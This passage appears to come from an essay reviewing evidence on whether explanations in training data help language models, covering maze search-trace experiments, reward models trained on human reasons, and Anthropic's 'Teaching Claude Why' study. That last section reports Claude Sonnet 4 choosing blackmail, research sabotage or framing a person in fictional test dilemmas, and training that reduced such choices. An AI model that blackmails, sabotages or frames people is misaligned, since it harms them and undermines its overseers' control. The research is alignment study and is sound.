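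For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand demonstrations, largely model-written text that people had edited. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero can't show how much these demonstrations helped, because R1 also went through other stages of training. R1-Zero shows that a capable base model can learn to solve hard problems without human explanations when a program can check its answers. A program can't check in the same way whether a story is engaging or a post is hateful.

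### Swapping the reasoning between problems

If training on written reasoning helps because of the content of the reasoning, pairing that reasoning with the wrong problem should remove the benefit. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this on mazes, where a program can check every step.

Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. A standard search algorithm called A* finds the shortest path by repeatedly exploring the square with the lowest value of:

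f = steps from the start + estimated steps to the goal

A square three steps from the start and an estimated five from the goal has an f of 8. The researchers recorded each square the algorithm considered, with its distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal, and used this record as the written reasoning. They trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes in three ways: with the solution alone, with the correct record followed by the solution, or with the record from a different maze followed by the correct solution. At test time, the models trained on records had to write one before giving a path.

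The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which the models found a path. All the models had trained on mazes without loops, generated by one method.

| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| No loops, but longer corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

Models trained on the swapped records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and both did far better than models trained on solutions alone. The swapped records had a much larger advantage over correct ones in a second experiment, where models trained on grids of randomly placed walls. These models solved 95.4% of cave mazes after training on swapped records and 62.1% after training on correct ones.

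The models had learned to write the kind of records they were trained on. In the first row of the table, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on correct records followed a valid search, compared with none from the model trained on swapped records. Reinforcement learning then raised the second model's accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5%, but its searches were still never valid.

Swapping only some of the records was worse than swapping them all. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when a small share of the mazes had the wrong record, then recovered as the share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the reasoning has to be consistent but doesn't have to be correct. A model that always sees irrelevant records can learn to ignore them when it finds the path, but with a mixture, it can't tell which to use.

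However, a record from another maze still shows how coordinates work and which squares are next to each other, and it gives the model more text to learn from than a bare solution does. So the experiment shows that the record needn't match the problem, but not that any text would work. People also didn't write these records. Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, so the effect isn't limited to models trained from scratch.

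*Position* (2025) describes similar evidence from an experiment that breaks written questions into smaller steps whose answers a program can check. Models trained on incorrect steps followed by the right answer did better than models trained on correct steps. People also rated different kinds of reasoning, and the kind they found clearest and easiest to read did not lead to comparable accuracy. How clear people find an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for training a model.

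These results resemble those for BERT, where directing attention to random words often worked nearly as well as directing it to the words people had marked. They differ from Lampinen's results with prompts, perhaps because a prompt gives the model only a few examples, rather than the thousands from which it could learn that the explanations are irrelevant.

### Reasons for preferring one answer

For open-ended requests, developers often ask people which of two answers is better. They use these preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train a chat model to write answers that score highly. The usual reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

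p(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. The choices alone don't show whether someone preferred A because it was correct or because it was longer.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected people's preferences between answers and their reasons for them. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons covering general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. For each comparison, three to five people each rated how much better one answer was and wrote a justification of one or two sentences. They could search the web but not use language models. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software.

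Wang and colleagues didn't measure what the justifications add to the preferences. They found that reward models did better when they wrote a critique before giving a score, with the best scores rising from 82.4% to 84.2% on one benchmark and from 73.7% to 75.1% on another. But the models wrote these critiques themselves, and the researchers had to start from a different model to make the method work, so the gain isn't evidence that human justifications help.

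*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) makes the missing comparison. It converts the human justifications in HelpSteer3 into checklists of separate points. A reward model then writes its reasons and a verdict, and earns:

reward = match with the human reasons × correctness of the verdict

If a correct verdict counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, a correct verdict with reasons scored at 0.6 receives a reward of 0.6, while an incorrect verdict receives 0 however good its reasons are. The control uses the same training process but rewards only the verdict.

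Models trained with the human reasons consistently did better than the controls, particularly in areas that require complex reasoning. On code, models trained only on verdicts had not reliably learned what makes a program correct. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model could earn a high reward for good reasons while giving a verdict that contradicted them.

This is some of the best evidence that human explanations can improve a large language model. The explanations came from people, and the control differed only in the reward. The result shows that reasons help beyond verdicts alone, but ruling out a benefit from the richer reward itself would require a further control with checklists from other comparisons. The method also avoids the problem with human wording, because the model writes in its own style and people's explanations affect only its reward.

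*R-Align* (2026) shows that training that rewards only verdicts can make a model more accurate but worse at reasoning. On HelpSteer3, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that came with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. As a result, the share of all cases in which it gave a correct verdict for the right reasons fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Training that also penalised wrong reasons raised this share to 54.0%. These results support supervising reasons, whether humans or models write them.

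### The reasons behind rules of behaviour

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave, but no list of rules can cover every situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn these values and will share results later. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI gave no measurements with these aims.

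Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model did something of this kind in 22% of tests.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it did not take the harmful option. This lowered the rate of harmful choices only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that told the model, for example, to think carefully about its role and act openly within the rules. They removed the instruction before training the model on these responses. The new responses also avoided the harmful option, but more often discussed the ethical reasons for doing so. Training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

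Both sets of responses showed the right behaviour. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because results were similar when the researchers made several of the datasets exactly the same size. However, besides changing the reasons, the added instruction may also have made the responses more cautious or more thorough.

#### Advice instead of refusals

Training on scenarios so close to the test might teach a model to behave well only in such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to around 1%, as did the largest set of scenarios, which had 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

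The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants the model to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting could have changed both the advice and the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

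The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written to target blackmail. In separate tests, models learned the facts in the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content, so the form of an explanation affected what they learned, as it did with the maths solutions.

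Language models wrote nearly all of this training text. People supplied the principles behind it and the instructions for generating it, and the models used these to write thousands of explained examples. The study is therefore weak evidence about explanations that annotators write one at a time, but it suggests that people may not need to write each explanation individually.

The results seem to conflict with the maze experiments, in which the content of the reasoning hardly mattered. One difference is that a program can check a path through a maze, and the training solutions showed exactly what a correct answer looks like. A model trained on refusals, however, could learn to avoid blackmail, to avoid anything that resembles the training scenarios, or to respect other people's authority over it, and the stated reasons help distinguish these lessons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained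 on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.
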